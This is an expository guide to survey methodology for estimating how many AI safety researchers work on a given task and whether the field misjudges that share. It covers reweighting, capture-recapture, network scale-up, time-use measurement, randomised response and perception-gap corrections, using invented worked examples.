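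It is more useful to work out how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion than to assume that all 300 work on the task, or that none do, since neither is plausible. The respondents appeared to overestimate the field's effort by 5 points, guessing 30% when 25% of them worked on the task. For their guess to be exactly right, 150 people would have to be working on the task, including 100 of the 300 non-respondents, or 33%. That isn't far from the 25% found among respondents, so the organisers have little reason to trust a gap of 5 points, though a gap of 20 might remain after allowing for non-respondents.

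### Reweighting by employer

The organisers know where the non-respondents work. Lab employees were much less likely to reply than other researchers, and those who did reply were more likely to be working on the task.

| | In the field | Answered | On the task | Share | Estimated number in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 300 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 120 |
| Outside labs | 200 | 140 | 26 | 18.6% | 37 |
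| Total | 500 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 157 |

Lab employees are 60% of the field but only 30% of the respondents. Reweighting gives each group its proper size:

0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 18.6% = 31.4%

After weighting, each lab respondent represents five people and each outside respondent about 1.4. The estimate rises from 25% to about 31%, so if the average guess stays at 30%, it goes from 5 points too high to slightly too low. The organisers should weight the guesses the same way, since lab staff may also guess differently from everyone else.

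This calculation assumes that, within each group, the people who answered are like those who didn't. That could easily be wrong. Suppose only 60 of the 300 lab employees work on the task, and they find the survey more interesting than their colleagues do. Twenty-four of them answer, but only 36 of the other 240 do. The organisers would receive the same answers as in the table, but the true share for the whole field would be about 19%. The raw figure of 25% would be too high, and reweighting would increase the error.

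The organisers cannot tell from the survey data alone which of these situations they are in. They could find out by choosing, say, 40 of the 240 silent lab employees at random and following up with one short question, a personal call and a larger payment. If all 40 answered and 16 said yes, the survey's 40% would look sound. If only six said yes, the organisers would know that the enthusiasts had answered first. Some of the 40 will probably still refuse, but following up with a small group and getting few refusals can be more informative than sending everyone another reminder. Grace mentions a similar idea, paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect on the answers.

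Reweighting also fails if nobody from a group responds. If one lab forbids its staff to reply, the organisers can only assume that its staff resemble those at other labs. Small groups also make the estimate less precise. Even if the 60 lab respondents are a fair sample, chance alone gives the 31% a margin of error of about 7 points either way, nearly all of it because the lab group is so small.

The weights also have to be right, and the organisers of a real survey may not know them. If labs employed half the invented field instead of 60%, the estimate would be 29%. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* describes the same difficulty in surveys of the effective altruism community, where response rates probably differ between groups, the membership keeps changing, and there is no complete count to compare the sample with. Organisers who are unsure of the weights should publish the estimate under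 several plausible sets of weights.

### Estimating how many people are on no list

Reweighting can't correct for people who never received an invitation. Suppose the organisers didn't know that the field had 500 members and had to estimate its size from two incomplete lists. One has 300 authors of safety papers and the other has 250 people who attended safety events. Since 180 people are on both, the lists include 370 different people and leave out the other 130 members.

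Ecologists answer this kind of question about animals by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method is known as capture-recapture, and researchers also use it for people. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), for instance, applies a version of it to deaths in the Gaza conflict. As *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) explains, the fraction of the second sample that was already in the first is an estimate of the fraction of the whole population that the first sample caught. Here 180 of the 250 attendees, or 72%, are also on the list of authors. If that list contains 72% of the whole field, the field has 300 / 0.72 members. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ names on the lists and m on both,

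N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 300 × 250 / 180 ≈ 417

The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the field between the two lists, that the organisers can match names correctly, and that being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. The last assumption is wrong here, and the estimate is 83 people too low. Researchers outside labs are more likely both to publish and to attend events:

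| | True number | Authors | Attendees | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 300 | 120 | 90 | 36 |
| Outside labs | 200 | 180 | 160 | 144 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 250 | 180 |

Applying the formula to each group separately gives 120 × 90 / 36 = 300 for labs and 180 × 160 / 144 = 200 for everyone else, and both are correct. The lists now only have to be unrelated within each group.

Lists can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two lists that tend to cover different regions. In the invented field, the organisers might replace the attendees with 220 profiles from a professional networking site, 180 of them belonging to lab staff. About 108 of those profiles would match names on the list of authors, and the combined estimate would be 611.

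Separating labs from the rest won't remove every connection between the two lists. If event organisers invite people who have recently published papers, the overlap will be too large within both groups and the estimates too low. A researcher whose employer lets her neither publish nor attend events can't appear on either list, and no version of the formula can account for her. The method is therefore weakest for the secret work that outsiders most need to know about.

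It is also unreliable for small groups. Suppose the organisers apply it to people who meet the narrow definition, using lists of ten and eight names with two in common. The formula gives 40 people, but one more shared name would reduce that to 27. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which tries out these methods in astronomy, recommends a correction by Chapman for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

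This gives 32 people if there are two shared names and 24 if there are three. It also gives a finite answer if there are none, but that answer would rest on very little evidence.

### Asking respondents about people they know

The network scale-up method uses what respondents know about their acquaintances, including those who are not on any list or refuse to answer. Epidemiologists have used it to estimate how many people inject drugs. In a simple example from *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014), the people in a sample have 100,000 connections in total, and 5,000 of those are to people who inject drugs, so an estimated 5% of the population injects drugs.

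In a coordination survey, the organisers would ask each respondent how many researchers in the field she knows and how many of those work on the task. Suppose 200 respondents report 8,000 acquaintances in total, counting a person once for each respondent who knows him, and say that 1,600 of these work on the task. The basic estimate is that 20% of the field works on the task.

The basic network scale-up method assumes that people form connections at random, that respondents know what their acquaintances do, and that respondents can count those acquaintances accurately. Feehan and Salganik report that earlier research has found problems with all three assumptions. AI researchers' connections are not random, for example, because researchers outside labs mostly know others outside labs.

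The organisers can measure how visible the work is by asking people who do it what fraction of their colleagues know about it. If the average answer is two thirds, respondents will have missed a third of their connections to people who do the work, and the corrected estimate is 20% divided by two thirds, or 30%. Respondents may also count acquaintances who have no qualifying projects. These false positives push the estimate up, and the correction doesn't remove them, so respondents need the written definition for the question about acquaintances as well.

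*Better Understanding the Population Size and Stigmatization of Psychologists* (Fox, Honeycutt and Jussim, 2022) applied the method to a research community. It estimated how many psychologists at PhD-granting departments in the United States had used at least one questionable research practice in the past year, such as reporting only the studies that worked. "Knowing" someone meant that each could recognise the other by face or name, that the respondent could contact them, and that they had been in contact within two years. The 279 respondents knew 46,828 psychologists between them, again counting some more than once, and identified 664 (1.4%) as users of such practices.

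The psychologists who admitted using these practices said only about 6% of their contacts knew. Correcting for this, and for a slight difference in how many people they knew, raised the estimate to 24.4%, with an interval from 10.9% to 58.7%. When Fox and colleagues asked a separate group directly about their own behaviour, 18.2% said yes. The two results are compatible, but the network estimate is so uncertain that it would be compatible with a wide range of results. It also depends on 56 people who admitted the behaviour, and people who wouldn't admit it may also have hidden it better from their colleagues.

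Fox and colleagues tested the method by estimating the number of psychologists with each of 24 first names, which they could check against the true numbers. The two were closely correlated (0.91), although the method tended to underestimate the numbers for more common names. This is encouraging evidence that people can count their acquaintances. But almost everyone knows a colleague's first name, so the test is weak evidence about whether people know what their acquaintances are working on.

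Researchers have less reason to hide most alignment work than to hide their use of bad statistics, so a larger share of their colleagues should know about it and the estimate should need a smaller correction. Confidential lab projects may be an exception. If only 6% of a lab researcher's contacts know what she works on, small errors in measuring that 6% will produce large errors in the estimate. The organisers should ask for numbers and never for names, and should let lab employees skip the question if even a number would reveal something their employer keeps secret.

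## Asking researchers how much of their own time goes to the task

In the invented field, 50 of the 200 respondents, or 25%, met the middle definition. Suppose these 50 spend an average of 30% of their working time on the task. If everyone works full time, they contribute 50 × 0.30 = 15 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the time share is 15 / 200 = 7.5%. A funder who takes the 25% as a measure of effort will think the task gets more than three times as much work as it does.

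### Four ways to ask

Organisers can ask about people's own work in at least four ways, each with a different weakness.

| Form | Model wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any work | "Between 1 May and 31 August, did you personally do any work that meets the definition above?" | Overstates effort, because brief involvement counts in full |
| Main project | "Which project took more of your working time than any other in those four months? Does it meet the definition?" | Misses everyone who works on the task on the side |
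| Percentage of time | "Of the time you actually worked in those four months, what percentage went to each of these activities? Your answers must add up to 100." | Relies on memory, and on how people divide work that has two purposes |
| Description | "Describe each project you worked on in those four months in two or three sentences. Say what you did yourself and what you hoped to learn. Leave out anything confidential." | Misses secret work and gives no measure of time |

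Asking researchers whether they do any work on the task can give a very different count from asking whether it is their main project. Suppose that, of 50 researchers who do some work on the task, ten spend 80% of their time on it, 20 spend 25% and 20 spend 10%, for a total of 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The first question gives a count of 50. The second gives a count of ten if the others all spend more time on another project, and it misses the 40 people who supply nearly half of the effort.

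Government statisticians have had this problem for decades. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the international standard for statistics on research and development, and its first edition dates from 1963. It notes that research is the main job of some people and only part of the job for others, such as professors who also teach. Counting only the first group underestimates the effort, and counting everyone who does any research overestimates it. The manual therefore asks countries to collect both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs), and treats FTEs as the main figure for international comparisons.

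A coordination survey can do the same by combining the last two forms. Respondents list their projects, briefly describe each one and say what percentage of their time it took, and coders decide which projects qualify. Weighting by time also reduces the effect of disagreements between coders. If one coder accepts five more people in every 100 than another does, and those people spend 10% of their time on the borderline projects, the headcount share rises by five percentage points but the time share rises by only half a point.

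The organisers should ask about all of a respondent's time, even if they care about only one part of it. KPMG's *Review of time allocation methods* (2012), a study of how British universities measure academics' time, cites research by Thomas Juster and Frank Stafford which found that people often exaggerate when asked about a single activity. Someone who has to divide 100% of their time between the task, other safety research, other AI work and everything else can't overstate one share without understating another.

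"Everything else" needs care, because much of a senior researcher's week goes on meetings and hiring. The OECD groups research administration with research and teaching administration with teaching. By the same rule, a team leader who spends a day interviewing candidates for a project on the task would count that day towards the task. For an activity with several purposes, *TrAC* (2025), the University of St Andrews' guide to its staff time survey, tells staff to split the time in proportion where possible. That works better for a meeting about three grants than for an experiment that makes a chatbot more useful and also tests an alignment method, since the same hours of the experiment serve both aims. Respondents could reasonably put anything from 0 to 100% of that experiment under the task, so the organisers should give them a rule, such as dividing the time equally between the aims.

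### Converting people into full-time equivalents

The OECD defines a full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours a person actually spends on research in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. In one example from the OECD's manual, a part-time employee works 40% of a full-time year and spends 60% of that time on research, but only for half the year, which comes to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

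The survey therefore has to ask how much each person works as well as how they divide their time. Part-time work also lowers the total in the denominator. If 40 of the 200 respondents worked half time, the group would amount to 180 FTEs, and the same 15 FTEs on the task would be 8.3% of its effort instead of 7.5%.

Overtime is harder to handle. Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week and spends 30 of them on the task. Dividing by a conventional 40-hour week gives 0.75 FTE, but a percentage question gives 0.5, because she spent half her working time on the task. By convention, the OECD never counts one person as more than one FTE, and it suggests that time-use surveys ask for contractual hours first and then percentages. Percentages keep the totals consistent with the number of staff, but they will understate the hours spent on the task if the people working on it work longer weeks than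 their colleagues.

Very small contributions are mainly a problem for the headcount. The manual suggests checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to be included, and it excludes from the headcount anyone left out of the FTE total. The 20 respondents who spend 10% of their time on the task are exactly at that threshold. If they spent 9% and the organisers applied the cut-off strictly, the headcount share would fall from 25% to 15%, while the time share would fall only about one point, to 6.5%.

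The length of the period matters in a similar way. A researcher who spends one day a month on the task has about a one in four chance of having worked on it in any given week. A question about last week would miss most people like her, but would still give about the right share of time, because those it did count would report a whole day. A question about the past year can count too many people. If ten people work on the task until June and ten others then replace them, it counts 20, although there were never more than ten at once. This is one reason the OECD prefers to count people on a fixed date.

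If the survey asks about a short period, that period must also be typical. The manual suggests that universities ask about one week during term and another outside it. AI researchers' workloads vary with conference deadlines and model launches instead of terms, so the organisers could send the survey to a different random quarter of the field every three months.

Finally, reweighting has to apply to people's time as well as to the headcount. Correcting for the low response from labs raised the headcount share from 25% to about 31%. If lab and outside respondents on the task both spend an average of 30% of their time on it, the time share rises from 7.5% to about 9.4%. If the 24 lab respondents on the task instead average 40% and the 26 outside labs average about 21%, the unweighted average is still 30%, but the reweighted time share is about 11%, because the people who spend the most time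 on the task work at labs, where the response rate was lower.

### How well people remember their hours

British universities have asked academics to account for their time since around 2000 under the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), which divides universities' costs between teaching, research and other activities. KPMG describes three permitted methods. Staff can report from memory at least three times to cover a year, keep diaries for a sample of weeks, or agree a workload plan at the start of the year and correct it at the end. TRAC stopped accepting one report from memory a year as its minimum standard because critics could blame the results on poor memory or manipulation. Even with three reports a year, an academic could be looking back more than six months, since each report covered four months and staff had up to two more to submit it. KPMG suggested that TRAC consider shortening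 this period.

Memory can be quite accurate over a short, definite period. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare ordinary workers' remembered hours with diaries of a single day. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, concluded from American and Belgian data that employees overestimate their hours by 5–10%. Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, tried to reproduce the American results and found that the earlier paper's main table contradicted itself, because one set of averages could be correct only if men made up minus 14% of the sample.

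Their own calculations from the same surveys gave a more useful result, which is that the error depends on the question:

| Question | Remembered hours | Diary hours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly hours, asked in the diary survey | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Usual weekly hours, asked in the earlier labour force survey | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| Actual hours last week, asked in the labour force survey | 39.7 | 39.5 |

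Frazis and Stewart used only diaries from the kind of week that the labour force survey asks about, and found that people had slightly underestimated their hours. Before asking about hours worked last week, interviewers asked whether the person had taken time off or worked extra hours, which probably helped people remember an unusual week. A coordination survey could similarly ask about holidays, deadlines and changes of project before asking for percentages. It should avoid asking what people "usually" do.

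None of this shows that researchers can remember how they divided their time between projects. Total working hours are unusually easy to recall because most people have a contract and a routine. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports that people overestimated paid work by 10–15% compared with diaries, housework by up to 50%, and volunteer work by far more. A safety project that a researcher fits around her main job may be more like volunteer work than paid work.

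An error that affects all activities equally cancels out in a percentage. If a researcher overstates both her hours on the task and her total hours by 10%, the percentage she reports will still be correct. It will be too high if she overstates her time on the task more than her time on other work. If the 50 respondents overstated their time on the task by 50%, the 15 FTEs would really be 10, and the time share would be 5%.

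The organisers can check this by asking a random group of respondents to keep diaries on a few randomly chosen days. Suppose people working on the task estimate from memory that it takes 30% of their time, but their diaries show 24%. Multiplying everyone's answer by 24 / 30 reduces the 15 FTEs to 12 and the time share to 6%. The group should include some people who said they spent no time on the task, because they may have forgotten small contributions. Diaries are also imperfect, because someone who knows the organisers are interested in the task may do more of it that week, and people who fill in a week's diary on Friday afternoon are relying on memory again.

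Diaries need not take more of people's time than other methods. In a 2021 review of TRAC published by the Office for Students, England's university regulator, universities estimated that sampled diaries took each academic 1.4 hours a year, compared with 2.2 for reporting from memory and 3.5 for workload planning. Reporting from memory was still the most common method, used by 44% of the universities that responded, while only 17% used diaries. Some 93% thought their data gave at least a fair and reasonable picture of how staff spent their time, but this is only partly reassuring because they were judging their own figures.

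### Flattering answers and safe answers

People who remember their time accurately may still have a reason to misreport it. KPMG describes a study of timesheets at a large British oil company, where employees whose managers checked the sheets tended to enter what they thought the managers expected. They also worried about whether their sheets looked consistent from one period to the next. In the 2021 review, universities that doubted their own data most often blamed a lack of accountability among academics, followed by bias in their answers.

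AI safety researchers may have reasons to overstate or understate their work on the task. A researcher at a nonprofit whose donors care about superintelligence has a reason to describe her work as relevant to it. So does a lab employee who wants her employer to look responsible. But another lab employee may be working on a method that her employer considers a trade secret, so "no" is the safe answer for her. If eight lab respondents hide their work and eight outside respondents exaggerate theirs, the unweighted headcount will be correct, but the organisers will wrongly conclude that labs neglect the task. Reweighting the responses would make the total wrong too.

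The simplest protection is to limit who can see the answers. The University of St Andrews' *Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC)* (2025) tells academics that only the finance staff who prepare the return see individual answers, that heads of schools see summaries, and that the university doesn't use the data in appraisals or promotions. It also asks academics to report what they actually did, not what should have happened. Organisers of a coordination survey could promise all of this, but nobody would believe them unless they were independent of the labs. They should also avoid publishing figures for small groups. If a lab has four people working on interpretability and the report says that 75% of them work on the task, their manager could easily guess which three.

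TRAC isn't a good guide to how many people would reply to a coordination survey. Universities reporting from memory got an average response rate of 76%, according to the Office for Students review, but they have to meet minimum rates and can lose research funding if they break the rules. A coordination survey has no such requirements or penalties, and a lab employee who finds a question dangerous can close the page.

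Free descriptions are the riskiest form of answer for lab staff, since two sentences about an unusual project may identify both the project and the respondent. Staff who can't describe their work could read the definition and the table of sample projects, decide whether each of their projects qualifies, and report only the percentages. Nobody could check their classification, but the organisers could estimate how much this matters by asking outside respondents to both describe their projects and classify them. If outside respondents count many projects that coders reject, lab staff are probably overcounting too.

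Every sensitive question should also have a "prefer not to say" option, because a refusal is easier to account for than a false "no". Lab staff may still worry that the organisers could link their answers to their names, especially if the organisers have to confirm where they work. This problem matters most when labs want to rely on each other's figures.

### Hiding each answer with a coin

Randomised response lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing much about themselves. Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965, and a later variant, called forced response, is easier to explain. Suppose the organisers want to know how many respondents work on a project that meets the definition but that their employer has not made public. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" regardless if it lands tails. Nobody else can tell whether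 a "yes" was a truthful answer or was required by the coin toss.

If 116 of the 200 respondents (58%) answer "yes", about 100 of those answers should be due to the coin flip. The other 16 or so come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 16%.

In general, let p be the probability of having to answer truthfully, π the true share and λ the share who say "yes". A fraction p of people say "yes" only if it is true, and the other 1 − p always say it, so

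λ = pπ + (1 − p)

and therefore

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / p = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 16%

The drawback is the precision. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically differs from the truth by chance, is

√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / p = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) / 0.50 ≈ 7 percentage points

The true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 30%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been about 2.6 points. The coin method would need about 1,450 respondents to match that, and the whole field has only 500 people. Even if all 500 took part, the randomness of the coin alone would leave a standard error of about 4 points.

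The organisers could make the answers more precise by raising p, but a "yes" would then reveal more. If the true share is 16%, even with a fair coin a "yes" raises the chance that a person is working on a secret project from 16% to 0.16 / 0.58 = 28%. A "no" is always true, so this version doesn't protect somebody who is embarrassed not to be working on safety.

Warner's original method protects both answers. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* explains that each respondent gets two statements and marks one, chosen at random, as true or untrue. Here the statements would be "I work on such a project" and "I do not work on such a project". One must be more likely to be drawn than the other, because with a fair coin half the answers would be "true" whatever people worked on. With a 75% chance of drawing the first, the standard error would again be about 7 points.

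The estimate assumes that people follow the instructions. Some will refuse to give a false "yes" when the coin toss requires it, especially if they think their employer might see it. If one in ten of the people without a secret project refuses, the share of "yes" answers falls from 58% to about 54%, and the estimate drops from 16% to under 8%. Respondents should toss a real coin, since few would trust a virtual one on the organisers' website. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, noted that there had been surprisingly few applications of the method after half a century of development. The method also doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement, and a lab may object to the question itself.

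### Hiding it in a list

A list experiment avoids the coin. The organisers split respondents into two groups at random and ask one group how many of these statements are true of them, without saying which:

- I have changed employer in the past three years.
- I reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I manage at least one other person.
- I studied physics at university.

The other group sees the same list with a fifth statement, "I work on an unpublished project that meets the definition above". If the first group averages 2.00 and the second averages 2.16, an estimated 16% of respondents work on such a project.

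Nobody has to lie or follow odd instructions, but the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If each is true of about half the respondents and they are unrelated, the standard error with two groups of 100 is nearly 15 points, about as large as the estimate. Matching the 2.6 points of a direct question answered honestly would take more than 6,000 people. Giving both groups two lists, with the sensitive statement on a different list for each group, would reduce the standard error to about 10 points. The organisers can also reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. This also protects people in the second group, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them.

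Either method is worth using only if enough people would answer a direct question falsely. If the true share is 16% and 200 people are surveyed, a direct question will usually come closer to it than the coin does unless false answers lower the result by at least 7 percentage points. It will usually come closer than the single list unless they lower it by nearly 15. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled 30 years of list experiments to see how much people hide. According to a summary by the political science site Poliscidata, the bias was often less than 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. Those experiments weren't about trade secrets, and a lab employee risking her job may hide more than an embarrassed voter. But with only a few hundred respondents, the organisers would usually do better to ask directly, protect the answers well, and save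 the coin for one question about secret work.

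## Asking researchers to predict what the rest of the field does

After reporting their own work, respondents predict how much of the field does the same. This is a second-order question, or a question about what other people think or do. Respondents can answer it without revealing anything confidential, but careless wording can make it look as if there is a perception gap when there isn't one.

### Asking for the same quantity twice

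In the invented field, the guesses that averaged 30% answered a question that didn't define the task. The organisers now ask again, with the middle definition on the screen:

> "'The field' means the 500 people on the survey's list, 300 of whom work at frontier labs. Out of every 100 of these people, how many do you think personally did any work between 1 May and 31 August that meets the definition above? How many did not? Your two numbers must add up to 100."

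This matches the question about respondents' own work in quantity (any work at all), population (everyone on the list) and period (the same four months). Respondents should be able to see the definition whenever they need it, as in the survey by Fox and colleagues, where psychologists could display it by moving the cursor over a phrase.

Suppose the median prediction, weighted by employer like the other answers, is 40%. The reweighted headcount share was about 31%, so

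perception gap = 40% − 31% = +9 percentage points

Subtracting the 7.5% time share instead would give a false gap of more than 30 points, because the respondents were predicting a headcount.

Psychologists have argued publicly about a similar mistake. In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) criticised an American survey for treating the share of psychologists who had ever used a dubious practice as a measure of how often it was used. If 60% of researchers have at some time left a measurement out of a paper, and they do so in 10% of their studies, the practice affects only 6% of studies.

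Matching the wording may not be enough, however. Fiedler and Schwarz also asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what percentage of all hypothesis tests involved each practice. The answers should have been far below the share of researchers who had ever used the practice, but they were nearly the same as the share who had admitted to it in the American survey. Fiedler and Schwarz suspected that people who can't work out such a percentage go by roughly how familiar the practice is. A sample of 35 students is weak evidence, but the organisers can test for the problem by asking a random half of their respondents for the headcount share and the other half for the time share. If both halves give a median of 40%, the respondents probably haven't registered which share they were asked for.

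Respondents may find it easier to predict the time share in two steps, first estimating how much of the field does some work on the task, then how much of their time these people give it on average. If a respondent answers 40% and 30%, the predicted time share is 12%, assuming everyone works full time.

The question asks for both numbers because asking for only one can distort the answer. *False Consensus About False Consensus* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2013) suggests that people recall acquaintances who fit the description but miss some of them. Suppose 40% of the researchers a respondent knows work on the task, and she recalls four fifths of whichever group the question mentions. She would answer 32% if asked how many work on it, and 48% if asked how many don't, which would imply that 52% do.

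| The question asks for | Her answer | Implied share on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Those who work on it | 0.8 × 40% = 32% | 32% |
| Those who don't | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 52% |
| Both, adding up to 100% | 32 to 48, scaled up | 40% |

The experiment behind this model had only 104 participants, divided between the three formats, so the evidence for it is thin. Asking for both numbers takes very little effort, though.

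Respondents also need to know how big the field is. A researcher who thinks that 150 people work on the task and that the field has 375 people will answer 40%, even though her count of 150 is almost exactly right. Giving respondents more help than this may be unwise. In spring 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups, and first told half of the participants how many people 3% and 20% of American adults would be. Those participants generally gave lower estimates, which were more accurate for small groups, such as transgender people, but less accurate for large ones, such as car owners. Their average error was higher than that of the other half.

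The organisers must also decide whether to ask respondents to predict what the whole field does or how people answer the survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing to predict the distribution of the survey's own answers. With this approach, the organisers know the correct figure exactly, however many people fail to reply. But in the invented field that figure would be the unweighted 25%, and a respondent who suspects that enthusiasts are more likely to reply would predict a higher number for the survey than for the field. Funders want to know about the field, so the organisers ask respondents to make predictions about everyone on the list.

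### Order, payment and spread

Asking respondents about their own work first makes them apply the definition to a real project before they apply it to other people's work. It may also make them think of their own work when they predict everyone else's. The little evidence available is reassuring. In one experiment at Stanford, reported in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), half of 80 students described themselves before estimating how many students were like them, and the other half did the reverse. The order made no relevant difference. A sample of 80 could easily miss a small effect, so the organisers should randomise the order and compare the two halves. Whichever order they use, respondents shouldn't be able to change earlier answers.

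A payment for accuracy gives people a reason to think before they type a number. It has to reward them for stating what they really believe, which a single prize for the closest guess may not do, because someone can improve her chance of winning by choosing a number that nobody else is likely to pick. A quadratic scoring rule avoids this. In the version that Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use, the organisers draw another respondent at random and score a prediction y as follows:

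- 2y − y² if that person works on the task
- 1 − y² if that person doesn't

If someone believes the true share is p and predicts y, her expected score is 2py − y² + 1 − p. This is highest when y = p, and any other prediction lowers it by (y − p)². To pay people for predicting the whole field rather than just those who replied, the organisers can draw each respondent with probability proportional to their survey weight.

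Researchers have only a weak incentive to report their true beliefs. If the organisers pay $20 times the score, a researcher who believes 40% and writes 20% expects to lose 0.2² × $20, or 80 cents. Larger payments would make people more careful, but would also encourage them to look things up or ask colleagues. The survey would then measure what they could find out in an afternoon, but the organisers want to know what they believed when they chose their projects.

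The organisers should publish the spread of predictions with the median, for example that a quarter of respondents predict 20% or less and another quarter predict 60% or more. They should also report predictions separately for lab staff and everyone else. If the median is 33% inside labs and 50% outside, people outside labs most need correcting.

The gap needs a margin of error too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* gives an interval for each country's gap. Canada's runs from an underestimate of 3.5 points to an overestimate of 1.2, so Canadians may not have been wrong. In the invented field, the 31% has a margin of about 7 points either way due to chance, and the median prediction has its own margin. With the spread above, the 9-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

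### What else could produce the gap

If the gap isn't due to chance, researchers may be misinformed about the task, but three other explanations are also plausible. The organisers can check each of these three by adding the right questions before the survey goes out.

#### False consensus

People who do something tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Ross and colleagues gave each of 320 Stanford students a short story and asked what percentage of their peers would make each of two choices, then which choice they would make themselves. In one story, a supermarket wants to use a customer's filmed remarks in a commercial, and 66% of students said they would agree to this. Those who would agree estimated that 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated that 57% would agree.

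The effect is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't determine whether the average estimate is too high or too low. Another story offered a choice between paying a speeding fine and contesting it in court. Those who would pay estimated that 72% of students would pay, and those who would contest it estimated that 52% would. Both estimates were too high, since only 46% chose to pay.

In its simplest form, false consensus can't produce a gap between the average prediction and the true share in a representative sample. Suppose everyone in the invented field starts from the correct 31% and moves a tenth of the way towards assuming that all researchers are like them. People who work on the task will predict about 38% and the rest about 28%, but the average is still 31% because 31% of the field works on the task. A gap appears if people who work on the task move further towards that assumption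 than the rest do, or if they are overrepresented in the sample.

The organisers can check for false consensus by comparing the predictions of people who work on the task with those of people who don't. If the first group predicts 52% on average and the second 35%, the 17-point difference looks like false consensus. But even the second group predicts more than 31%, so the organisers need a further explanation.

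The effect may be a reasonable inference rather than an error. Somebody who knows only her own answer, and who starts out considering every possible share equally likely, should expect two thirds of the others in her group to agree with her. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of whether people share the meanings of everyday words, found that participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. AI safety researchers know more about their field than that, but much of what they know comes from the people around them. Galesic and colleagues asked participants about both their own social circles and the whole population, and the two sets of estimates showed closely matching patterns. The survey's organisers can make the same comparison by using the question about acquaintances from the network scale-up method. If researchers who know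 similar people give similar predictions, whatever they work on themselves, they are generalising from their acquaintances, and figures on the rest of the field should help them.

#### The pull towards the middle

People overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, reanalysed a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their compatriots were immigrants, Christians, unemployed and so on. The estimates followed this pattern for 95 of 98 items. Americans surveyed by YouGov thought that 65% of adults had finished high school when 89% had, but were almost exactly right about the share with children (58% against a true 57%).

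Landy and colleagues explain this as a sensible response to uncertainty. A person who isn't sure of a share combines what she knows with what shares are usually like, and she does so in log odds, the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder:

log odds of the answer = γ × log odds of the perceived share + (1 − γ) × log odds of a typical share

Here γ is the weight she gives to her own information. Suppose a researcher has perfect information about the task, gives that information a weight of one half, and takes 50% as the typical share. The log odds of 31% are ln(0.31 / 0.69), or about −0.80, and those of 50% are zero. The midpoint is −0.40, which converts to 40%. The whole 9-point gap could therefore appear even if nobody in the field has a mistaken impression of the task.

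Under the same assumptions, people would overestimate the 5% in the narrow tier by about 14 points and underestimate the 60% in the broad tier by about 5 points. Organisers who didn't know this might conclude that researchers are deluded about one kind of research and too modest about the other.

The check is to ask for predictions about control tasks, which are other activities whose true share the organisers know from records. They should cover a range of sizes:

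| Control task | True share | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke at a named safety workshop last year | 10% | 25% |
| Reviewed papers for a named conference last year | 30% | 40% |
| Has published a safety paper | 60% | 55% |

Given these results, a prediction of 40% is normal for an activity that 31% of the field does, so the organisers have no evidence that researchers misunderstand this task in particular. If the median prediction for the task had been 60%, the controls would account for 9 points of the error and leave 20 unexplained. Landy and colleagues found that a correction of this kind reduced the typical error in the 14-country survey from 17 percentage points to 6. It also reversed the direction of the error for 43 of the 98 items. For example, respondents in every country overestimated its share of immigrants, but in most countries they did so by less than the formula predicted.

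*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) returned to this account, and *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) replied that it is incomplete. In Kardosh and Sklar's experiments, people who saw a set of faces of which 45% were Black estimated the share at more than 50%, although a pull towards the middle should not push an estimate past the middle. Participants also overestimated Black faces by more than white ones when each made up 25% of the set. Kardosh and Sklar think that people notice and remember minorities more, and accept that both mechanisms probably contribute. Control tasks should therefore be about as conspicuous as the task itself. If researchers constantly discuss superintelligence and never discuss reviewing, a control question about reviewing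 will correct for the pull towards the middle but not for the extra attention that superintelligence gets.

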